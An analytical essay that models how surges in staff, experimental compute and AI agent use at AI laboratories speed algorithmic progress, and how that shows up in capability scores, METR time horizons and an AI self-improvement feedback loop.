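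Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million a year on research: $65 million on experimental compute, $30 million on staff and $5 million on agents. If its managers allocate the budget well, the last dollar spent in each category adds the same amount of research input. Otherwise, they could get more from the same budget by moving money between categories.

One percent more experimental compute costs $650,000, or 0.65 percent of the budget. Spending 0.65 percent more on every input would raise research input by 0.65 percent. Since an extra dollar is equally productive whichever input it buys, spending the same $650,000 on experimental compute alone has the same effect. The weight of experimental compute is therefore 0.65, its share of spending.

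Cunningham and colleagues derive this for any number of inputs. A company that minimises cost buys each input X up to the point where its price p is proportional to the research input that one more unit adds, dR/dX. This gives:

share of spending on X = p × X / total spending = (dR/dX) × X / R

The right-hand side is the percentage rise in R from 1 percent more of X. The step assumes that doubling every input doubles R, which costs no generality because lambda absorbs any diminishing returns to research as a whole. With S for spending shares, and L, E and K for staff, experimental compute and agent compute, input growth is:

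n = S_L × (growth of L) + S_E × (growth of E) + S_K × (growth of K)

Total research spending gives the same number by another route:

n = growth of research spending − average growth of input prices, weighted by the same shares

If spending triples in a year (1.10 log points) and compute, which makes up two thirds of the budget, becomes 30 percent cheaper, research input grows by 1.34 log points. Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing price index suits AI research, because compute prices fall quickly while wages do not.

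### Staff, chips and research spending

The number of staff at leading AI laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI data cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Headcounts at OpenAI and Anthropic grew within the same range from 2022 to 2024, so there is no clear sign that hiring has sped up or slowed down. These figures count all employees, and the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate. Tadepalli allows for growth of 1.9- to 3.2-fold a year.

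The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff have a weight of one third and compute two thirds, and compute grows at the world rate, research input grows by 1.03 to 1.16 log points a year, a range that includes the running example's 1.10.

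Most research compute goes to work other than training the models that companies release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or a tenth, went to the final training runs of released models. The total is based on press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The reports said the research cost was spread over "multiple years", so Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. For GPT-4.5's final run, it used the number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price, whose ranges imply a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. For the other models, it estimated the number of calculations in training and converted that into a cost with standard assumptions about chip use and rental prices.

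Final training runs also took a small share of R&D compute spending at two Chinese companies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put it at 12 percent for Z.ai and 23 percent for MiniMax, based on the documents for the companies' stock market listings. The rest of the spending covers experiments, generating training data, and training models that were never released. Shares of spending can differ from shares of computation because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

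OpenAI's research compute may be growing faster in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of total compute for 2026, roughly three times its total compute budget for 2025.

| OpenAI's compute spending | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
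|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | $5 billion | $9 billion (projected) | $27 billion if its share stays the same |
| All uses | $6.8 billion | About $17 billion | About $50 billion (committed) |
| Share for research and training | 74 percent | About 54 percent | 54 percent (assumed) |

Total spending rose about 2.5-fold in 2025, but research spending rose only 1.8-fold because a growing share went to serving customers. If research kept its 2025 share in 2026, its compute spending would triple, and the growth rate of that spending would rise from 0.59 to 1.10 log points a year. If compute has a weight of two thirds in research input, research input would end the year 0.34 log points higher than if compute spending had kept growing at its 2025 rate. This could be seen as a surge in 2026 or a lull in 2025, depending on the baseline. The figures come from several separate estimates,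 and those for 2025 and 2026 are not final.

### A hundredfold rise in agent compute

Agent compute has grown much faster than staff or experimental compute. *GPT‑5.6*, OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of a model family, reported that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference (running models that write code for the company's own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months.

If total research compute had not changed, agent compute would also have grown 100-fold, or by 4.61 log points. With a constant weight of 5 percent, this growth would have added 0.23 log points to research input, a rise of 26 percent. For the laboratory in the running example, this would raise input growth from 1.10 to 1.56 log points a year for half a year. If lambda and beta are both 1, growth in the software level would peak 19 percent above normal. The software level would be 6 percent above its baseline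 path when the surge ended and eventually 26 percent above it.

| Weight of agent compute | Rise in research input from 100-fold growth | Long-run lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5 percent | Half a month |
| 5 percent | 26 percent | 2.5 months |
| 10 percent | 58 percent | 5 months |

The 26 percent estimate leaves out the compute that agents take from experiments. If agents went from using 0.05 percent of research compute to using 5 percent, experiments would lose about 5 percent of their compute. With a weight of roughly 0.6 for experiments, research input would rise by about 22 percent instead of 26.

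A constant weight is a poor assumption for so large a change. The weight is agents' share of research spending, and OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in a closely related measure, agents' share of research compute. That share must have started below 1 percent, because it cannot exceed 100 percent. Agents might have accounted for 5 percent of research spending before or after the increase, but are very unlikely to have done so both times. A constant weight also implies that research stops without agents, although laboratories did research for years before they had any.

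How much the shift raised research input depends on why agents used so little compute before. If agents were already useful but OpenAI's staff were slow to adopt them, the gain could be as large as the table suggests. But if OpenAI had matched its use of agents to their usefulness all along, moving chips from experiments to agents would add almost nothing, because the last dollar spent on each was equally productive. Research input would then rise mainly because newer models do more work per dollar.

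That gain could be small. Suppose agents' share of research spending rose exponentially from 0.05 to 5 percent, averaging about 1 percent. If a dollar of agent compute came to buy ten times as much work over the same period, research input would rise by only 2.5 percent.

AI companies have not published the actual share, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what any laboratory spends on agent compute for research. AI 2027's 2025 *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company would use 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 percent for their experiments.

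Other measures of agent use at OpenAI have also risen steeply. Internal use of agents, measured in tokens (the units of text that models process), grew about 22-fold in the six months to July. OpenAI reports that the median user's output in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median researcher's spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 a day in June and $600 in late August, or $150,000 a year over 250 working days. He guesses that a jump in late July came when staff got access to the model that later became GPT-6 Astra.

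None of these figures measures research progress, as OpenAI acknowledged in July. A later figure is that agents at OpenAI now work 3.1 days for every human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this doesn't measure research progress either. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown significantly too.

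### When one input cannot replace another

Agents still depend on people for part of the work. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that researchers delegated very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks.

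Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, sigma. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when staff become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. If sigma is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. A common formula for research input with two inputs is:

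R = (w × E^q + (1 − w) × L^q)^(1/q), where q = (sigma − 1) / sigma

Here, E is experimental compute and L is research labour (human or AI), both relative to their starting levels, and w is the starting weight of compute. If sigma is 1, the formula becomes E^w × L^(1 − w), and the weights stay constant. If sigma is 0, R equals the smaller of E and L.

Suppose compute has a weight of two thirds and stays constant while labour expands.

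| Sigma | R if labour triples | R if labour rises 10-fold | R if labour rises 100-fold | Weight of labour after the 10-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 5 percent |
| 1 | 1.44 | 2.15 | 4.64 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 1.55 | 2.96 | 16.0 | 61 percent |

With a sigma of 0.5, adding labour alone can raise research input, R, by at most half. Most of that gain comes from the first tripling of labour, after which the weight of labour shrinks towards zero. A surge in labour alone would therefore stop raising R long before the laboratory stopped adding labour. With a sigma of 2, the weight of labour rises as labour is added, so assuming a constant weight would understate the effect of the surge.

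Sigma also determines which input matters most in the long run. If experimental compute keeps growing by 1.19 log points a year and staff by 0.86, the annual growth of R approaches 0.86 when the two are complements and 1.19 when they are substitutes.

The same reasoning applies to the tasks within research. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do some tasks and only humans can do the others. At his baseline sigma of 0.61, if AI could do half of all tasks, even unlimited agent compute would raise research input to at most 5.9 times what the human staff could achieve alone. With a sigma of zero, the limit would be 2 times. The model leaves out experimental compute, and including it could lower the limit further.

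It is still unclear how strongly experiments and labour depend on each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument by Epoch AI that if the two are complements, an acceleration from better software can last only until compute runs short. When it made this argument, Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of this dependence for AI research, and it pointed to other parts of the economy, where complementary inputs are common.

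### Two conflicting estimates

To estimate sigma from AI companies' own choices, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 annual observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies minimise cost, then:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + sigma × ln(wage / price of compute)

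Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the data provider PitchBook and compute prices from chip rental rates. They took average pay from financial statements for most years at DeepMind and for OpenAI's first three years. For the remaining pay data, they used job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources.

Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and research compute per employee rose by a larger factor than the relative price of compute fell. This gives an elasticity of substitution (sigma) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour appear to be close substitutes.

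But the amount of compute a useful experiment needs may grow with the size of the models that a company trains. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version, in which the input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models:

number of near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, x is 1,000. In this version, the cost of an experiment rose faster than wages, because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. But companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they could not easily use staff instead. The estimated sigma is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Sigma cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean that extra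 researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

| Data or method | Sigma with raw compute | Sigma with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Only wage differences that follow local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

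Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check. The estimate of 0.89 is an exception because it is below 1, which would make compute and labour weak complements, but its standard error of 0.10 does not rule out a value of 1.

If a laboratory triples its staff but keeps its compute fixed, and compute has a weight of two thirds, research input rises by 57 percent in the version with a sigma of 2.58 and does not rise at all in the version with a sigma of zero.

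Neither estimate is reliable, mainly because of the figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs that year. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio were constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

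The problem is worse for the version with near-frontier experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of experiments never changes, so the data contain no variation in the input whose effect is being estimated. Training compute also appears on both sides of the fitted equation, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

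A sigma of zero is also hard to reconcile with steady algorithmic progress. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, while OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in 2025. If research compute grows no faster than fourfold a year, the number of near-frontier experiments stays flat or falls. With a sigma of zero, research input would do the same, and progress in a semi-endogenous model would slow. Researchers may have avoided this by learning more from small experiments, which would mean that x has risen. For a surge of only hiring or only agents, it is therefore safer to assume some loss from bottlenecks than to rely on either extreme.

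### Growth that can continue and shifts that must end

A company's experimental compute can grow because the world has more chips, because the company gets a larger share of them, or because it uses more of its own chips for experiments. Only the world's stock of chips can grow without a fixed limit.

| Source of growth | Recent change | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips | 3.3-fold a year | No fixed limit, but rising cost and longer construction |
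| OpenAI's share of that stock | Up by about a third in 2025 | Ends at 100 percent or well before |
| Research's share of OpenAI's compute spending | Down from 74 to about 54 percent in 2025 | Less than a doubling |
| Share of research compute outside final training runs | About 90 percent at OpenAI in 2024 | At most 11 percent more |
| Agents' share of research compute | Up 100-fold in six months | Unknown, since the current share is unpublished |

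Even the growth of the world stock may slow. Yearly investment in AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion, and Epoch AI argues that a faster expansion would require dramatic economic changes. Epoch AI also expects the growth of laboratories' total compute to slow because larger data centres take longer to build.

Laboratories could then keep their largest training runs growing by taking compute from experiments. Epoch AI thinks they could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of total compute. At that rate, if final runs began at a tenth of research compute and research compute grew 3.3-fold a year, their share would reach 23 percent after two years. Experiments would have about 14 percent less compute than if the shares had stayed constant.

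Hiring has no fixed limit over a few years, but it cannot continue at recent rates for long. A company with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would have about 1.2 million after five years.

Growth in agent compute will also have to slow. Once agents use more than 1 percent of research compute, their share cannot rise another 100-fold. When the share stops rising, agent compute can grow only as fast as total research compute, and the surge from this shift ends even if agents keep their larger share. The work agents do can still grow faster than their compute if newer models accomplish more per chip, but then research input depends on the software level.

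## From faster algorithmic progress to capability scores

Outsiders see the test scores of a leading laboratory's released models, not its software level. Those scores depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so a speedup in algorithmic progress causes a proportionally smaller speedup in test scores.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is the software level multiplied by training compute, A × T, so their growth rates in log points add. If the software level triples in a year (1.10 log points) and training compute grows 4.5-fold (1.50), effective compute grows by 2.60 log points, or 13.5-fold. A new model should then be about as capable as one trained with last year's algorithms and 13.5 times last year's compute.

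Using effective compute to predict capabilities assumes that only the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency matters, so tripling either has the same effect. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, gives reasons to doubt this. For example, training a small model to imitate a larger one makes existing abilities available with less compute but does little to extend what the best models can do. *GATE* uses effective compute anyway, partly because major AI laboratories use it in their planning.

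### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The first release drew on nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. A simple average would mislead, because models take different tests and 60 percent on a hard test is worth more than 60 percent on an easy one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a solution from educational testing, in which one formula covers every result:

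expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−alpha × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and alpha is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when C equals D. A statistical procedure estimates all the values together from the benchmark results, without using release dates or training compute. The estimated C is the model's ECI.

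The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI notes that the index has no maximum. The scale places Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.

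### The slope on compute

Cunningham and colleagues regress the ECI on the natural log of training compute across models and find a slope of about 6.5. Doubling compute therefore adds about 4.5 points, and increasing it tenfold adds about 15. They assume that capability depends only on effective compute, so they apply the same slope to gains in algorithmic efficiency. They treat the slope as constant because the relationship looks close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude.

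The true slope may be lower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, compares models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family. Models of the same generation share their algorithms and data, so differences in score reflect compute. The average slope converts to about 4 ECI points per log point. Ho and colleagues warn that a regression across all models tends to overestimate the slope, because newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

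Recent ECI scores from Epoch AI are consistent with either figure, assuming training compute is proportional to model size within a generation. The largest Llama 2 model used ten times as much compute as the smallest and scores 15 points higher, a slope of 6.6. The largest Llama 3.1 model used about 50 times as much as the smallest and scores 14 points higher, a slope of 3.5.

### A check against the observed pace

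With a slope of 6.5, tripling the software level and increasing training compute four- to fivefold every year would raise the score by 16 to 18 ECI points a year. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Ho and colleagues' estimated rate for the period after April 2024 converts to about 16 points a year.

This agreement is partly luck. The estimate that software triples every year comes from models released up to 2023, and Cunningham and colleagues note that data on training compute are scarce for models released since 2024. Ho and colleagues estimate that the index rose by only about 8 points a year before April 2024. The formula would have predicted twice that, even though its growth rates come mostly from that period. A slope of 4 implies 10 to 11 points a year, which is a little too high for the earlier period and too low for the later one.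 The conversion from log points to ECI points could easily be off by 50%.

### The surge in ECI points

In the running example, the laboratory's research input grows ninefold instead of threefold for one year, and lambda and beta are both 1. Suppose its training compute grows 4.5-fold a year throughout. Without the surge, its best model's ECI score would rise by 16.9 points a year.

The surge adds 3.3 points to the ECI in its own year, 2.8 in the next and 0.7 in the third, for a long-run total of 7.1. The ECI rises fastest on the last day of the surge, at 5.7 points a year above the normal rate. Software is then improving 80 percent faster than normal, but the ECI is rising only 34 percent faster, because more than half of its normal growth comes from growth in training compute, which has not sped up.

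On a chart, the line steepens gradually during the surge and returns almost to its old slope over the next two years. It then continues parallel to the old line, 7.1 points above it.

Measured in time, the lead in capability scores is also smaller than the lead in software. The surge eventually puts the laboratory's algorithms one year ahead, but it does not increase the laboratory's training compute. Scores rise by 16.9 points a year, so a gain of 7.1 points is equivalent to five months of progress.

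The effect on a single benchmark depends on that benchmark's slope. The full 7.1 points would raise a 50 percent score to 64 percent on WeirdML and to 82 percent on ARC-AGI.

### More training compute or more research compute

A laboratory can use additional chips to train a larger model or to run more experiments. Suppose it keeps its research input on the baseline path and lets training compute grow 13.5-fold instead of 4.5-fold for one year. Its training runs then use three times as much compute as they would have. The table compares the resulting gain with the gain from the research surge, in ECI points above the baseline path.

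| Years since the surge began | Training compute | Research input, lambda = beta = 1 | Research input, lambda = beta = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1 (surge ends) | 7.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Long run | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Training compute raises capability as soon as the larger model is ready. The ECI rises 7.1 points a year faster than normal throughout the surge, and the extra growth stops when training compute returns to its old growth rate. Research compute first has to produce better algorithms, so its effect builds slowly and continues after the surge.

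The two routes reach the same level here because r is 1. If r were 0.83, the estimate for chess, tripling research input would eventually add only 5.9 points.

The difference in timing also matters when a laboratory divides a fixed stock of chips. In 2024, final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. If a laboratory with that split doubled the share for final runs, its next model would gain 4.5 ECI points, but experiments would lose a ninth of their compute. That loss would eventually lower the ECI by about 0.5 points, if compute has a weight of two thirds in research input. A laboratory may still prefer experiments, since larger models cost more to serve and failed large runs are expensive.

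### The surge in METR's time horizon

According to Whitfill and colleagues, METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, rises by 0.45 percent for every 1 percent of additional effective compute. From this figure and the horizon's past growth, they infer that algorithms improved by 1.27 log points a year, or 3.5-fold. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in effective compute, and therefore the same share of the growth in the time horizon.

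When the surge ends, software is improving at 1.8 times its normal rate. The horizon then grows at 0.54 + 0.46 × 1.8 = 1.37 times its normal rate, so a doubling time of seven months falls to about five.

In the long run, the surge adds one extra year of algorithmic progress. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon grows by 1.19 log points a year, and algorithmic progress accounts for 46 percent of that, or 0.55 log points. The horizon therefore ends up 1.7 times as long as on the baseline path. A model that would have had a ten-hour horizon has one of about 17 hours, which is a lead of five and a half months.

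If the horizon normally doubled every 4 months, as it may have done since 2024, the same share would make it 2.6 times as long, but the lead would still be 5.5 months. The share is a larger source of uncertainty, because the 95 percent interval for algorithmic progress runs from 0.67 to 3.61 log points a year. That puts the share between 31 and 71 percent and the lead between about 4 and 8.5 months.

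A second method gives a larger effect. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and on that line the horizon doubles with about every 4.5 ECI points. The surge's 7.1 points would triple the horizon. Much of the disagreement between the two methods comes from how steeply scores rise with compute. If they rose by 4 points per log unit of compute instead of 6.5, tripling software efficiency would double the horizon, which is closer to Whitfill and colleagues' result.

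### Algorithms that help large models more

Measuring progress in effective compute assumes that an algorithmic improvement multiplies compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models of two designs: the LSTM, a standard design until 2017, and the transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

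The advantage of the transformer therefore grows with scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes such progress as a change in the exponent of the scaling law, the formula that relates a model's performance to its compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found such changes to be negligible, but that result came from a statistical fit to existing models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compared the designs directly.

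They then extrapolated their results to the training runs of 2023. In the revised version of the paper, they estimate that better algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023. The switch to transformers and a better division of compute between model size and training data account for 88 percent of that gain, measured in log points. Both changes help large models more than small ones. At small scales, all the innovations they considered together reduce the compute needed by less than a factor of 100.

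Scale also affects how fast algorithms appear to improve. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models that use the same modern algorithm with increasing amounts of compute. Their measured efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

A surge in research input has less effect if part of measured algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs. For example, if half of the annual tripling came from larger runs, the surge would eventually add 3.6 ECI points instead of 7.1. Training compute would then account for more of the same total growth in scores.

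Better algorithms may also have to wait for larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here, algorithmic progress raises capability only while A is below T. If a surge pushed A above T, the additional progress would have no effect on capability until training compute caught up. If training compute stopped growing before then, the laboratory could not use its best algorithms at all.

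A laboratory that adds many small experiments could also miss good ideas, because a design that helps only in large models may look mediocre in a small experiment. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If training compute were fixed, they might instead look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

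The size of these effects today is uncertain. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than commercial models have. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

### Disputed rates of algorithmic progress

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of large models, based on Gundlach and colleagues' method; threefold from an older study; and 3.5-fold and tenfold from two studies that also count later stages of training. Ho and colleagues estimate sixfold a year from the ECI data, but their results range from onefold to fiftyfold depending on the model family and statistical error.

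With a fixed slope of 6.5, tenfold algorithmic progress a year would add 15 points annually even without any growth in training compute, which is already as much as the index has actually risen. A faster rate of algorithmic progress therefore requires a lower slope to fit the same data. For each rate, the next table uses the slope that gives a total of 14 points a year when training compute grows 4.5-fold annually. Research input follows the running example, so the surge always puts algorithms one year ahead.

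| Algorithmic progress per year | Slope that fits 14 points a year | Long-run gain from the surge, ECI points | Lead in scores, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 5.8 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 3-fold | 5.4 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| 3.5-fold | 5.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| 6-fold | 4.2 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| 10-fold | 3.7 | 8.5 | 7.3 |

The gain from the surge varies much less than the estimates of algorithmic progress. Progress in log points is two and a half times as fast in the last row as in the first, but the gain is only 60 percent larger. In every row, the surge adds as many points as algorithms normally contribute in one year.

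This calculation depends on how fast training compute has grown. If it has grown more slowly than 4.5-fold since 2024, algorithms must have contributed more of the 14 points, and the surge would add more.

### Benchmark ceilings

A benchmark cannot measure further progress once models answer nearly everything correctly. On a test with the slope of ARC-AGI, a capability gain of 7.1 points would raise a score of 98 percent to only 99.5 percent. The same gain also has a small effect on low scores, raising 2 percent to 8 percent.

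Models now move quickly through the middle range of a benchmark, where scores are informative. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the benchmark's hardest tier, while Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent. Their ECI scores differ by only 12.5 points, less than a year's normal progress. Someone who followed only this benchmark would see little movement, then a sudden jump, then little movement again, even if capability had risen steadily.

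The ECI reduces this problem by adding harder benchmarks as models improve. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent. But the index still needs new tests that the best models can partly solve. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them so far. Scores for the best models are also imprecise. The 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, which is almost as wide as the entire long-run gain from the surge.

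## Surges when AI does part of the research

AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, so their research input rises when their software improves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is speeding up its work by delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which better AI expands the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI.

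This loop makes the lasting gain from a surge larger and slows the return to normal growth. If the loop is strong enough, growth never returns to normal.

### The loop gain

To include the loop in the growth equation, divide research input into two factors:

R = X × A^f

Outside input, X, is the staff and chips that a laboratory pays for. The exponent f is the percentage rise in research input when the software level is 1 percent higher. If f is 0.6, doubling the software level raises research input by 52 percent, even if the laboratory hires nobody and buys no chips. Substituting this into the growth equation gives:

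growth rate of A = theta × X^lambda × A^−(beta − lambda × f)

The equation has the same form as before, with outside input in place of research input and a smaller difficulty parameter. Ideas still get harder to find, but better software also supplies extra research, which offsets part of the added difficulty. The fraction it offsets is the loop gain:

loop gain = lambda × f / beta = r × f

Burtsev derives an equivalent ratio in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) and calls it a reproduction number, the epidemiological term for how many people each infected person infects. Suppose extra staff and chips would eventually raise the software level by 1 percent without the loop. With a loop gain of 0.6, that 1 percent supplies enough research to add another 0.6 percent, which leads to another 0.36 percent, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5 percent.

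### Loop gains below, at and above 1

If the loop gain is below 1, growth still returns to normal after a surge. With nX for the growth rate of outside input, written nX0 before the surge and nX1 during it, the earlier results become:

long-run growth rate of A = r × nX / (1 − loop gain)

level gain in the long run = e^(r (nX1 − nX0) D / (1 − loop gain))

half-life of a small gap = ln 2 / (lambda × nX0)

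The loop multiplies the lasting gain, in log points, by 1 / (1 − loop gain). If total research input grows as fast as it would without the loop, the loop also slows the return to normal, because part of that growth comes from better software and only the rest, nX0, determines the half-life.

When the loop gain is exactly 1, the extra research fully offsets the added difficulty. If outside input is constant, the growth rate stays constant too. A laboratory that triples its staff and chips and then keeps them constant would permanently triple its growth rate if lambda is 1, as in Romer's model. If outside input keeps growing, growth accelerates.

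Above 1, growth accelerates even with constant outside input:

g(t) = g0 / (1 − beta × (loop gain − 1) × g0 × t)

Suppose the loop gain is 1.2, lambda and beta are both 1, and the software level initially grows by 1.10 log points a year. The growth rate doubles after 2.3 years and again 1.1 years later. According to the formula, the software level becomes infinite after about 4.5 years. If the laboratory tripled its staff and chips at the start, all these times would be a third as long.

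No real technology can reach an infinite level, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field expects one to. He points out that the usual equations omit the generation time, which is the time one round of the loop takes. If each round takes at least six months, AI systems can complete only a limited number of rounds by any given date, so the software level stays finite. It could still grow faster than any exponential. In one of Ord's examples, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the technology level. The loop gain then falls toward 1 without reaching it, and growth keeps accelerating without the level ever becoming infinite.

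Burtsev finds a similar limit for small improvements. With a loop gain of 1.2 and a delay of six months before an improvement speeds up research, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most 0.36 log points a year, no matter how much research a laboratory does.

### A rough estimate of the loop gain

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI research is to a loop gain of 1. They set r to 1 and use the slope of 6.5 ECI points per log point of software progress. The loop gain then reaches 1 if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach a loop gain of 1 if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

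To estimate the actual effect, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. They assume that AI had no clear effect on productivity in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, so the fourfold rise works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded.

Dividing 9 by 15 gives a loop gain of 0.6 (0.56 before rounding). The lasting gain from a surge would then be 2.5 times as large in log points. If total research input normally grows by 1.10 log points a year, better AI contributes 0.66 log points and outside input contributes 0.44. With a lambda of 1, the half-life of a small gap rises from 0.6 to about 1.6 years.

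The next table applies this to the running example, with staff and chips tripled relative to their baseline and lambda and beta both 1.

| Years since the surge began | Growth relative to normal, no loop | Growth relative to normal, loop gain 0.6 | Level gain, no loop | Level gain, loop gain 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| 1 (surge ends) | 1.80 | 2.28 | 1.67 | 1.99 |
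| 2 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 2.56 | 5.08 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 2.85 | 8.03 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2.98 | 12.1 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 3.00 | 15.2 |
| Long run | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 15.6 |

The loop makes little difference during the surge because the software has had little time to improve. Afterward, growth takes ten months instead of five to fall halfway back to normal, and the long-run lead is two and a half years instead of one.

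The comparison assumes that total research input grows at the same rate with and without the loop. But Cunningham and colleagues base their growth rate of 1.10 log points a year on staff and chips, which are outside input. If outside input alone grows that fast, the half-life stays at 0.6 years and the surge again gives a lead of one year, but the loop raises normal growth in the software level from 1.10 to 2.75 log points a year. If the loop gain had jumped from zero to 0.6 all at once, growth would have taken about 14 months to rise halfway from 1.10 to 2.75.

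### How weak the estimate is

In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. Its weakest input is the fourfold rise in productivity. That figure comes from engineers' own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold.

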